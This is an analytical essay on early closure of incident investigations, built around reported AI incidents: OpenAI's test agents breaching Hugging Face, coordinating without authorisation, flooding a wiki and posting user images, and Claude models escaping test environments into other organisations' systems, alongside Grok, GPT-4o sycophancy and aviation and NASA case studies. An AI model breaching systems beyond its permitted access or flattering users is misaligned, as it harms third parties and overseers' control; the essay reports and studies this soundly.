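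OpenAI's usual practice could help explain why its responders didn't halt the test. If they often halted tests because of activity they could not explain, a lack of information is a plausible reason they didn't do so this time. If they normally restarted a test as soon as they had patched the flaw, early closure was a habit. Some records of this practice may eventually become public. Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. Eight states have since sued.

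The two faults need different remedies. A company that lacks information needs better channels between teams. OpenAI's action plan provides some, including clearer rules about who must take part in the response and a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, such as unauthorised coordination between agents. Better channels do little for people who already have the facts and have explained them away. The plan addresses this problem with a stricter rule that responders should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

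That rule is a sensible defence against settling on an explanation too early, because a plausible explanation is no longer enough to keep a test running. It would have stopped the June test, since the alert was not false, but only if OpenAI had classed the alert among the most severe. Staff who believed they were watching a normal hacking test might not have done so.

The same episode weakens one of OpenAI's reassurances. The company says that its present system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be right, though OpenAI had improved the monitoring using the kinds of behaviour it found in this incident. An alert also only helps if somebody acts on it, and the test continued after OpenAI's staff received one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

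### What OpenAI did well and what it left out

OpenAI named itself as the source of the attack one day after discovering that it was responsible, before Hugging Face had publicly identified anyone. Waiting much longer would have been risky, because Hugging Face's records contained the address of an OpenAI system and its investigators might soon have reached the same conclusion. The early admission still helped the investigators, because it ended their search for a criminal and gave them access to evidence from the attacker's side.

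OpenAI also deserves credit for dating its updates and placing them above the original post, which it left in place so that anyone can compare them. In July it called its more capable model "pre-release", which made it sound like the next product. A week later it explained that the model was an internal prototype. Hugging Face was less careful with one of its corrections. Forlini noticed that the company had quietly edited its timeline to clarify that the intruder had exploited a Modal customer's program and had not compromised Modal itself.

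On 28 July OpenAI announced that it had deactivated the prototype. According to the August report, staff shut down another version from the same model family the next day. That version had seen little use and may have posed no danger, but the announcement had given the impression that the matter was finished.

OpenAI also brought in outsiders. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate its findings, and two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the models' behaviour. Redwood Research says it took no payment, and METR (2026) records that OpenAI supplied more data when the reviewers pointed out gaps. Their review mostly covered 7 to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's own investigation process. That period began on the day the tests resumed, so it did not include the decisions of 27 June and 5 July.

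The action plan is specific enough for outsiders to test at least parts of it, and some of the measures were expensive. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models, moved staff to safety and security work, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Axios reported that it also delayed the release of its next model, Astra. Such delays are better evidence of learning than any wording in a post, because a company racing its competitors would not delay its work just for appearances.

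The August report still has some large gaps. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the models, and that the report contains no code and omits the messages between agents that staff had shown at Black Hat. The accompanying post does print some of the agents' messages and extracts from their written reasoning, which show how an agent justified continuing to attack Hugging Face. Neither document includes similar material from the staff, so readers cannot learn how those on call justified letting the test continue. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, so it may yet explain this.

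The number of other victims kept growing after the report. On 4 September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a wiki for German software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised to publish a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In July OpenAI had told the public before anybody else could, but it confirmed the wiki episode only after others had found it.

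Later that month OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties about its models' activities, as *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports. In July it had described a "small number of cases". Many of the newer cases were minor, such as unwanted posts that a website's owner had to clean up, and OpenAI still considers the attack on Hugging Face the most severe it has found. But the dozens of organisations affected make it harder to describe the models' behaviour as an outlier.

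An update on 25 September qualified another reassurance, OpenAI's August statement that the Hugging Face incident had not affected its customers' data. OpenAI disclosed 53 instances in which agents in its research environment had posted user-supplied images to image-hosting sites, at unlisted links. The August statement covered only the Hugging Face incident, so it may still be correct, but few customers would have realised how narrow it was. OpenAI said it had removed most of the images and was working backwards through its records month by month from July.

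## Does settling on an explanation early stop the search for causes?

Settling on an explanation early probably does stop the search for causes in some cases, but how often is uncertain. Accident researchers have described several ways a first explanation can end an investigation. Large studies of airlines, car makers and rocket launches fit the idea loosely, although each measured something else. The best-documented case is NASA's loss of two space shuttles. The inquiry into the first loss took months but still stopped too early in the chain of causes.

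### The stopping point

Every cause has causes of its own, so investigators have to stop somewhere. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that where they stop depends on a "pragmatic stop-rule". People tend to stop when they reach something familiar, something they know how to fix, or the end of the records, though none of these shows that the explanation is complete.

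The most familiar point at which investigators stop looking for causes is a mistake by the person closest to the accident. In an article on human error for the European Union's workplace safety agency, Rasmussen writes that investigators typically name a pilot, a process operator or a train driver as the root cause. As a result, organisations have put great effort into training schemes, safety campaigns and work designs meant to prevent human error.

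Suppose a boiler repair company runs an AI support tool on its website. One night a customer writes that a carbon monoxide alarm keeps sounding and asks how to stop it. The tool replies that the battery is low and tells the customer to take it out. The customer does so, goes back to bed and wakes up in hospital. Each row in the table gives a reason for the row above.

| Where the inquiry stops | The fix that follows | What the fix leaves in place |
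|---|---|---|
| The customer took out the battery | A notice telling customers never to disable an alarm | The tool still gives the advice |
| The tool mistook a real alarm for a low-battery warning | A filter that blocks advice to disable alarms | The tool may misread other dangers, such as a smell of gas |
| Its help pages covered flat batteries but not gas leaks | A new page on carbon monoxide | Other gaps in the help pages |
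| Tests before launch covered only bills and appointments | Tests of emergencies before every release | Pressure to shorten or skip the tests |
| Managers judged the tool by how few customers it passed to staff | A new target, and a rule that staff handle every safety question | The faults in the rows above, until somebody repairs them |

The company may be tempted to stop at the second row, because the fix is quick and visibly works. An engineer can write the filter in an afternoon, and the tool then gives a safe answer when somebody repeats the customer's question. The filter is also urgent, because changing the managers' target would not help a customer whose alarm sounds tonight. Adding it ends the search too early only if the company then stops looking for causes.

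Even the last row leaves the explanation incomplete, because the chain starts from the tool's advice and omits whatever was leaking carbon monoxide into the customer's home. If the boiler company had serviced the customer's boiler the month before, its mechanics need to know about the leak, but the people repairing the AI tool might not ask about the boiler.

### Why the first answer lasts

Investigators tend to find the kinds of causes they have been taught to look for. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight accident investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*. Any such manual contains a theory of accidents, because it directs investigators to certain factors. These manuals generally covered people, technology, organisation and information, and all treated accidents as the result of chains of causes that combine. Each cause that investigators find typically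 becomes a specific problem to fix. The study examined only manuals, so it can't show how many causes investigators missed in practice.

People without a manual also have theories of safety. OpenAI first understood the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security problem, and a company that looks for security holes will usually find some. Reiman and Rollenhagen point out that people sometimes explain a serious accident in a way that preserves a mistaken theory of safety, even though the accident ought to have exposed it.

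Deadlines, limited resources and political pressure also restrict how deep an investigation can go, even though the people in charge often promise "to leave no stone unturned", as IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, notes in its *Loss Prevention Bulletin*. Investigators are often looking for somebody liable, which gives them another reason to stop once they have found a person who broke a rule.

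An organisation can also dismiss an accident that happened elsewhere. Cook and Woods, in *Distancing Through Differencing*, describe how people list the differences between their own workplace and the scene of an accident, and conclude that they have little to learn from it. Their case is a chemical fire during maintenance in the clean room of a large high-technology factory, which safety systems put out automatically. The organisation was effective by almost any standard, yet its managers, safety officers and workers took a narrow view of the event. Some of the differences people cite are real, which makes the habit hard to notice. A plumbing company whose support tool uses a different AI model could truthfully call the boiler company's case different, and never check whether its own tool would tell a customer to disable an alarm.

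Argyris used the term "defensive routines" for habits that protect people from embarrassment and so prevent them from finding out what caused it. A manager who says "let's not point fingers" may be helping staff speak freely or diverting attention from the manager's own decision. People often have reason to be defensive. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes an article by Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn. In it, she describes asking executives what share of their organisations' failures were truly blameworthy. They usually said 2 to 5 percent, but when she asked what share were treated as blameworthy, they said 70 to 90 percent. These are only the executives' guesses, but an employee who believed the same would think carefully before reporting a mistake.

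Public pressure can end before anybody knows the cause. Resodihardjo defines a blame game as lasting until the public is satisfied with the response to the blame, for example because somebody has resigned. Resodihardjo also describes one theory that organisations respond defensively at first and make concessions only when this fails to reduce the blame. If that is right, a first explanation that satisfies the public removes the main reason to produce a second.

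Finally, an organisation may destroy evidence when it restores its service. If the boiler company switches to a newer AI model, rewrites the tool's instructions and clears its stored conversations, the dangerous advice may stop without anybody learning what caused it. Saving a copy first, as OpenAI's responders did on 5 July, takes little time, but the copy is useful only if somebody reads it.

These mechanisms are believable, but accident reports contain examples of almost any habit. To show that settling on an explanation early makes failures more likely to recur, researchers would have to compare organisations that stopped looking for causes with organisations that kept looking.

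### What airlines learned from varied accidents

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, came fairly close to this comparison. They studied 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997, and asked whether airlines learned more when the causes were varied. They expected several different causes to make it harder for airlines to settle for "blame the pilot".

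An airline executive described two accidents that the airline had within a year. A pilot took off without de-icing the plane, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace the drive covers on another plane's engines, so both engines lost oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated, but because they were so different, the airline looked further and found that its emphasis on leaving on time had led both the pilot and the mechanics to rush. If only one accident had happened, the airline could easily have blamed a careless employee and stopped looking.

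To measure variety, coders sorted the causes in reports by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, into 23 categories. Haunschild and Sullivan then calculated

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with a single cause scores 0. Two mechanical faults and a pilot error score 0.64, while one mechanical fault, one pilot error and one maintenance error score 1.10. For each airline, they combined the scores from the previous three years, with full weight for the most recent year, two-thirds for the one before and one-third for the earliest. They also allowed for the airline's size, age, profits and number of earlier accidents, among other things.

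Airlines whose earlier accidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents and incidents. The average rate was about 4.1 per 100,000 departures. The rate was about 0.9 lower with each one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of causes within individual accidents, and about 1.7 lower with the same increase in variety across an airline's accidents.

The types of error that became less common suggest that something had changed inside the airlines. Airlines with more varied causes later had fewer errors by pilots, cabin crew, ground crew and maintenance staff, but not by air traffic controllers or passengers, whom an airline has little power to retrain.

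Haunschild and Sullivan did not observe anybody closing an investigation early or late. They took the causes from NTSB reports, so federal investigators had largely decided where to stop. An airline's accidents may look simple in the record because they really were simple, not because investigators stopped early. Haunschild and Sullivan also could not tell whether airlines had stopped blaming pilots and looked deeper, or whether the pilots themselves had learned more from a wider range of accidents. Even the fall in pilot errors may partly reflect a change in how investigators wrote their reports.

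The result also did not hold for the dozen largest airlines, which showed no benefit from variety in their own accidents. Their accident rates fell as the whole industry gained experience, perhaps because they had departments to study other airlines' accidents or because regulators watched them more closely.

### Forced recalls and failed launches

An organisation that acts only when forced to has a good reason to do the minimum and move on. *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004) compared voluntary and forced recalls by car makers in the United States from 1966 to 1999, and set out two opposing predictions. Outside pressure might make a company defensive without changing how it works, or it might disrupt the company's habits and make it examine the problem properly.

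The first prediction fit the evidence better. Car makers whose earlier recalls were voluntary had fewer forced recalls later, which Haunschild and Rhee attribute at least partly to shallower learning after forced recalls. For example, a company ordered to replace a faulty brake hose might replace every hose and satisfy the regulator without ever asking how the fault got through its tests.

But the number of later forced recalls is an imperfect measure of learning. A car maker that starts routinely recalling cars before the regulator orders it to will have fewer forced recalls, even if it builds just as many faulty cars. Companies that recall cars voluntarily may also have had better engineers all along. The study therefore supports the claim that voluntary and forced recalls have different consequences more strongly than the claim that early closure explains the difference. The effect also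 varied between specialist car makers and those with a wider range.

Rocket launches offer a cleaner measure because failures are usually obvious. In *Failing to Learn* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found that organisations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones. According to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business, they studied more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year, organisations retained 89 percent of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34 percent from a success.

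Calling an event a success can end the search for causes early. In 2002, a piece of insulation broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged one of its booster rockets. The mission went ahead safely, and *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) reports that there was little follow-up. A few months later, a piece of insulation struck Columbia, and its crew of seven died. This time investigators held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. The researcher, Desai, attributes the difference to NASA considering the Atlantis flight a success and the Columbia flight a failure, though insulation had come loose in both.

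Much of this research has a serious statistical problem. The usual method predicts the next failure from the running totals of past successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tests this method on simulations of 1,000 events, each with a 1 percent chance of failing at random. No learning was possible in these simulations, but the method still usually found statistically significant evidence of learning from failure.

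After each failure, the total number of failures stays the same while successes accumulate, so every completed run is a series of successes followed by a failure. Within a run, a higher count of successes therefore seems to predict failure, while across runs, past failures seem to make another failure less likely. Running totals also drift, which makes the usual significance tests unreliable.

The paper then applies the method to liver transplants in American hospitals. Surgical teams again appear to learn from their patients' deaths, but the effect is only about half as large as the one the method found in random data. A better method, which considers only recent operations, finds no sign of learning in about 111,000 transplants. If one patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same hospital was, if anything, more likely to die within a day too.

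*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists both the airline study and the rocket study among those that used similar methods, but does not claim to refute either. The rocket study is more vulnerable to its criticism because the study's main result depends on these totals, and the figures of 89 and 34 percent come from an extension of the same model. The airline study probably holds up better because its main result concerns the variety of causes rather than the number of accidents, and it used a moving three-year window, which is close to what the paper recommends.

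### NASA's repeated mistake

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan compares the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 with the loss of Columbia in 2003. Challenger was lost because hot gases eroded rubber seals called O-rings, and Columbia because foam insulation struck it. Both problems had been occurring for years, and NASA's staff had come to regard them as normal.

According to Vaughan, when a damaged seal was followed by a flight with less damage or none, engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem and understood its limits. Each safe return seemed to confirm this. NASA held a formal review before every launch, with open and adversarial discussion at four levels. But because the senior people at these reviews depended on the project teams for information, they usually received the team's evidence together with its conclusion that it was safe to fly, so each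 review in effect settled the same question again.

The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident looked well beyond the technical fault. It criticised a safety office that depended on the rest of NASA for its money and staff, and a launch schedule that NASA lacked the resources to meet. But it ultimately blamed the communication failures on middle managers and inadequate rules. It did not name NASA's culture as a cause, or the budget decisions by the White House and Congress that had put the agency under pressure.

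NASA's changes mostly matched these findings. It transferred some of the responsible managers, and others retired early. It also rewrote the rules for launch reviews, built systems to track faults and brought astronauts into management. These changes were sensible, but the Columbia investigators found few differences between the organisational causes of the two accidents. In a passage quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, they concluded that a "silent safety program" and schedule pressure had returned.

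"Too often, accident investigations blame a failure only on the last step", the Columbia investigators wrote, as quoted in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*. The Board's *Report Volume I* says that unless NASA changed its management, the investigators had "no confidence" that other corrective actions would make the shuttle safer.

Vaughan gives three reasons why the changes recommended by the 1986 commission did not prevent the loss of Columbia, and only one of them, the causes the commission missed, is an example of early closure. NASA also failed to carry out some of the changes as instructed. For example, its new safety office lacked direct authority over safety staff elsewhere in the agency, whose funding still came from the activities they were supposed to oversee. Other changes were good but did not last, partly because of later political and budget decisions.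 These last two problems would have hurt NASA even if the commission had found every cause.

Forgetting may be enough to explain many repeated failures. Liu and Triantis's *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors* describes a cycle in which a serious error makes an organisation concentrate on safety until its attention fades. Such an organisation could investigate one accident perfectly and still have another like it ten years later.

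Vaughan's agreement with the Columbia investigators also counts for less because Vaughan worked on their staff and they based their comparison on Vaughan's earlier research on Challenger. Investigators are likely to find the kind of cause they look for, whether that is organisational problems or careless pilots. But some of the evidence, such as the record of who paid the safety staff, doesn't depend on anyone's theory.

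The Columbia case also includes an early explanation that did not stop the search for causes. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam at a press conference and discounted it as a probable cause, saying "We were comfortable with it." The investigators continued and concluded that foam had struck the wing. Dittemore could not make them accept his explanation, and an early explanation is much more dangerous when the person giving it can also end the inquiry.

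### Long inquiries, weak fixes

Thorough investigations in hospitals often fail to produce strong fixes, which suggests that settling on an explanation early is not the main obstacle to learning. The hospital staff in Kellogg and colleagues' review looked past the first explanation that occurred to them and held formal inquiries designed to find deeper causes, but their fixes were mostly weak, such as asking people to be more careful.

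One reason may be that investigators can't change what they find. A hospital team that concludes a ward had too few nurses at night can't hire more, but it can organise a training session within days. Lundberg and colleagues (2010), in *What you find is not always what you fix*, point out that investigators are supposed to identify causes and then remove them, but cognitive and political biases and other constraints get in the way. Even if the boiler company's investigators traced the failure to the managers' target, they might still recommend a notice to customers if they had no power to change the target.

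Hospitals also have trouble learning from problems too small for a formal inquiry. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* reports that Tucker and Edmondson studied nursing in detail and concluded that hospitals were not learning from the problems their staff encountered every day. Hospitals often produce weak fixes even for the serious problems they formally investigate, and longer investigations alone are unlikely to correct either weakness.

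Some accidents have simple causes. In 1995 a flight attendant on a Delta Airlines plane was seriously injured in turbulence after failing to sit down when the pilot had warned everyone to do so. The official report gave that as the cause. Haunschild and Sullivan found that when airlines had several accidents with the same single cause, they later had fewer single-cause accidents of that type, but not fewer accidents with several causes. An airline that quickly settled on a simple explanation for a simple accident could still learn from it, and a six-month inquiry might have taught it nothing more.

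Complicated explanations have dangers too. Haunschild and Sullivan cite earlier researchers who argued that complex causes are ambiguous, which leaves room for biased interpretations and myths. A determined investigator can nearly always find another contributing factor, and an organisation that lists 40 factors may fix none of them. An organisation can also use a long investigation as an excuse for saying nothing.

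A quick, incomplete account can prevent a great deal of harm. Within an hour, the boiler company could make its tool pass every message about an alarm to a member of staff. By the next morning, it could warn other companies that the tool may confuse a real alarm with a flat battery. It would be reckless to wait until it understood all five rows of the table, because the first two, which it would know by then, would be enough to protect those companies' customers.

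Those who receive a warning also have to act on it. Haunschild and Sullivan mention that British Airways had recommended changes to the Concorde's water deflector in 1995, and that Air France had not made them when one of its Concordes crashed in 2000.

The boiler company can give an early account without closing the inquiry if it is open about what it doesn't know, as Hugging Face was about its attacker. It would also help to set a date for the next update and name someone who has to explain if nothing has changed by then. A sentence such as "this was caused by a software error, which we have fixed" tends to end an inquiry, because it leaves nobody with a question to answer.

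### Would the same organisations have failed anyway?

Organisations that close investigations early probably differ in other ways from those that don't. A boiler company with two software engineers may stop investigating at the filter because it needs both of them elsewhere. It may also have another accident because two people can't properly test an AI tool. Early closure would then be correlated with repeated failure, but requiring every investigation to stay open for a month might make things worse by using up the engineers' time.

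Size makes a big difference in the airline data. The largest airlines had 1.2 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, while medium-sized regional airlines had 8.8. Haunschild and Sullivan allowed for size and several other characteristics, and they got similar results when they compared each airline only with itself over time. That comparison removes the effect of lasting differences between airlines, such as flying in an area with bad weather, but not the effect of changes within an airline, such as a new head of safety who both investigates more widely and buys better equipment.

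Comparing short and long investigations can also mislead, because organisations close simple cases quickly and keep hard ones open when they can't explain them. The comparison might show more repeat failures after long investigations, even if those investigations had helped.

Hindsight creates the opposite bias. People call an inquiry premature after the accident has happened again. If the first explanation was right, or the organisation was lucky, people rarely write about how soon the inquiry ended. NASA became the standard example because it lost a second shuttle, but many other organisations may have stopped at a similar point and never had another accident. Researchers would need to include those organisations to estimate the effect of stopping early.

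The evidence for AI incidents is weaker still. The studies by Richards and colleagues, Popchanovska and colleagues, and Chincholikar and Chawla can't measure the effect of ending the search early, because they did not record when a company stopped looking for causes or compare how often failures recurred at companies that stopped early and companies that continued. OpenAI's restart of its tests in July 2026 looks like an example of stopping early, but it is a single case with more than one possible explanation.

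AI companies could test this idea more easily than airlines can, because they can put the same request to a saved copy of an AI system as often as they like, while an airline can't repeat a flight under exactly the same conditions. A company could take 100 near misses and toss a coin for each one. On heads, the team would close the case as soon as it had a working fix. On tails, it would have to look for at least two more causes before choosing its fixes. A second team, which did not know the result of the toss, would then try related requests on each repaired system.

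For the boiler company's tool, these might include questions about a smell of gas or a smoking socket. If settling on an explanation early does harm, the systems in the first group should give dangerous answers more often. Looking for more causes might improve the fixes only because the team spent longer on them, so a third group could spend the same extra time improving the first fix. The experiment would not show whether managers had changed their targets. The company would also have to save the model, its instructions and the logs from each near miss before anyone restored the service.

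## Do AI companies' own postmortems prevent repeats?

An AI company's own postmortem often gets a particular fault fixed, but there is little sign so far that it prevents similar failures. xAI published an explanation of a failure by its chatbot, Grok, in May 2025, and Grok failed publicly again within two months. In September 2025, Anthropic published a detailed postmortem on worsening answers, and its customers were complaining about the same problem again the following March.

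The table asks the same questions of four company accounts.

| | OpenAI, flattering GPT-4o (2025) | xAI, Grok (May 2025) | Anthropic, worse answers (2025) | Anthropic, agents under test (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | Four days after the rollout ended | About a day after the change | About four weeks after the first bug began | Six days after finding the incidents, three months after the earliest one then known |
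| Cause named | Too much weight on short-term feedback | An "unauthorized modification" | Three infrastructure bugs | A contractor's test with internet access left on by mistake |
| Management decision named | Launching despite testers' doubts (second post only) | None | None | Relying largely on one layer of defence (a later post) |
| Fixes promised | Tests for flattery; bad behaviour can block a launch | Published instructions, stricter review, round-the-clock monitoring | Changes to internal processes | More monitoring, stricter checks on contractors |
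| Later correction | A fuller account three days later | Lawmakers were still asking in July what xAI had changed | A third bug, eight days after a notice that listed two | A fourth incident and a new diagnosis |
| Similar failure afterwards | Unclear, because flattery is a matter of degree | Antisemitic posts in July, abusive images in early 2026 | Worse answers in spring 2026, from other causes | A much wider search found nothing else as severe |

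### OpenAI's two posts about flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had seen the problem by that Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. It wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also pointed out that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users, and promised to let people choose between several. That choice helps people who find ChatGPT's tone irritating, but it doesn't address sycophancy towards people who enjoy having their bad plans praised.

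Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a less comfortable account. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the tests before release specifically measured it. The automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users try a new version so that the company can compare their reactions. OpenAI favoured these results over its testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it now described as "the wrong call".

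OpenAI also changed its technical explanation. It had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It now believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check.

OpenAI's first post justified only technical repairs and more testing. Once the company had publicly acknowledged its launch decision, it could make a more important promise, to block future launches over bad behaviour even when users liked the new model. This is close to double-loop learning, because OpenAI was changing its rule for deciding what to release.

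The software developer Simon Willison had called the first post "relatively thin". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was delighted with the second and compared it to a good postmortem of an outage. But in that post, OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided to launch, without explaining who had the final word or whether a deadline influenced the decision. It also didn't explain why the first post, on 29 April, had left out the testers' doubts. The company had weighed those doubts before the launch, so somebody there must have known about them, although whoever drafted the post may not have.

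It is hard to say whether the failure happened again, because the rollback restored an earlier version of a model whose flattery OpenAI's staff had already been discussing, and no clear line separates a friendly chatbot from a sycophantic one. The promise to block launches is easier to check. OpenAI did delay its Astra model in 2026, but the delay followed the break-in at Hugging Face, a far more serious failure than flattery, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI had retained the lesson of 2025.

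### What xAI fixed after each failure

In February 2025, Grok briefly censored some of its sources. xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee for the change, according to The Decoder. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before it answers anyone. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the company admitted someone had bypassed its review process for such changes.

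By xAI's own account, the same kind of failure happened twice in three months. One person could still rewrite Grok's instructions for every user, whatever the company had changed after the first failure in February.

According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI promised in May to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without a review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed. Publishing the prompts was an improvement because outsiders could read them and object.

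In July, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic content. xAI apologised and blamed a code update that had made Grok prone to echoing users' extremist posts. A rule against unauthorised changes does little to prevent failures caused by the company's own updates. A letter to xAI that month, published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2025), asked which checks the company had enacted since May and whether any of its tests covered the risk of Grok promoting violence against Jews.

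Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026) describes the next failure, which was of a different kind. People replied to images on X with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok complied. Nobody needed to tamper with its instructions. Of the promises xAI made in May 2025, only the monitoring team could have helped much, and only if it had the power to switch the feature off.

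Each fix was reasonable for the failure that had just happened, but did little to prevent the next one. A plausible common factor is that xAI did not test well enough how Grok would behave in public, though only xAI's records could confirm this. None of the three promises covered such testing. A more sympathetic possibility is that nobody yet knows how to make a chatbot behave reliably, in which case even a company that learned a lot from each failure would keep having them. Chicago Policy Review points out that other companies' models misbehave too, even though their makers have strong motives to prevent it.

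### Anthropic's worsening answers

Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 went into far more technical detail than xAI's statements. Some users of its Claude models had been getting worse answers since early August. In its status notices, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic described two bugs on 9 September and announced on 12 September that it had found the root causes. The full postmortem, published on 17 September, covered three bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, they sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and made the system choose lower-quality responses too often.

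Outside developers pointed to the difficulty of running Claude on three hardware platforms, as Anthropic does, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). An engineer at another company with a similar setup could read the postmortem and look for the same faults.

Anthropic also addressed users' suspicions, insisting in a notice that it never deliberately made Claude worse because of high demand (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*). Its postmortem attributed the problems to "infrastructure bugs alone" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). That may well be a fair answer to the suspicion, but "alone" claims too much as an account of causes, because someone had also decided how closely to check the quality of live answers and how quickly users' complaints should reach the engineers. The Decoder reports that Anthropic admitted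 the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

In March 2026 Claude's answers began to get worse again, this time mainly in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives three new causes. On 4 March the company reduced the tool's default amount of reasoning to make it faster. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning in some sessions, and on 16 April it added an instruction to be brief, which made Claude's code worse.

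None of these faults repeated the 2025 bugs. But users again noticed the problem before Anthropic could confirm it, and the company wrote that at first neither its tests nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the faults. If the 2025 postmortem was meant to help Anthropic notice bad answers sooner, it did not do enough.

The full explanation came on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that in the meantime users had assumed they were at fault. The charge of silence is slightly unfair, because Anthropic announced the 4 March change inside the product and reversed it on 7 April. The charge is fairer for the bug, which Anthropic fixed on 10 April and explained almost two weeks later.

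Anthropic's 2026 account does include a management decision, to reduce reasoning, which the company called "the wrong tradeoff". This admission is more useful to readers than another bug would have been. But it seems to conflict with a sentence near the top of the same post, "We never intentionally degrade our models". Anthropic presumably meant that it doesn't degrade them secretly or to save money, but it had knowingly accepted slightly worse answers in exchange for speed.

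Anthropic also tested one of its fixes on the original mistake. When engineers had AI models review the faulty code, the newest Claude model caught the bug if it could see all the related code, while an older model missed it. Anthropic then began giving its AI reviewer access to more code. This test is better evidence that the fix would have worked than a promise alone, but it covers only one bug.

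### Blameless postmortems

Many software companies hold "blameless" postmortems. After an outage, the engineers involved write down what they saw, what they did and why it seemed sensible at the time, and the company promises not to punish them for what they write.

The reasons for blameless postmortems are mostly practical. An engineer who typed the wrong command may be the only person who knows what was on the screen, and is unlikely to volunteer it if doing so could lead to dismissal. The method also assumes that another competent engineer would probably have made the same mistake, so dismissing the first one would not fix the problem. Asking why the system accepted the command is more useful. In February 2025, xAI instead blamed an employee for a change to Grok's behaviour. A blameless account would have concentrated on why one employee could make that change.

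Critics say postmortems can leave out executives' choices. The timeline usually starts when something breaks and ends when the service is back, so it leaves out a budget decision from the previous year. Engineers usually write the postmortem, but they weren't at the meeting where managers made that decision, and they may depend on those managers for promotion. A rule against blame also makes it awkward to mention a choice that only one executive could have made, since every reader inside the company will know who it was. At the dental software company, engineers could write an honest, detailed timeline that starts with the receptionist's request and never mentions the confirmation step that managers had rejected eight months earlier.

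This is a good criticism of how companies use the method, but the rule only protects people from punishment and does not require anyone to leave out decisions. OpenAI's second post on GPT-4o and Anthropic's April 2026 post both described a bad decision without naming who made it. Both could also have explained what the people in charge knew at the time. The promise not to punish is easier to justify for an engineer on a night shift than for an executive, whose job includes answering for the conditions the engineer works in.

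Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) applies the idea of a blameless postmortem in an unusual way. After its models caused harm during tests that a contractor had built, Anthropic cited "a blameless postmortem culture" and promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This was generous to the contractor and much better than blame-shifting. But Anthropic attributed the faulty set-up to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, and readers still can't tell whose job it was to check that the internet connection was off.

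### Did OpenAI's disclosure make others look?

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check its own test runs, according to Anthropic. It began searching the records of 141,006 runs on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's first post, and found three incidents in which Claude models had gone beyond a test environment and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. When Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, it encouraged other AI companies to carry out their own searches.

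The search probably uncovered three incidents that nobody would otherwise have found. The earliest dated from April, and neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached had noticed anything. In a letter from the Office of Representative Casar, members of Congress wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

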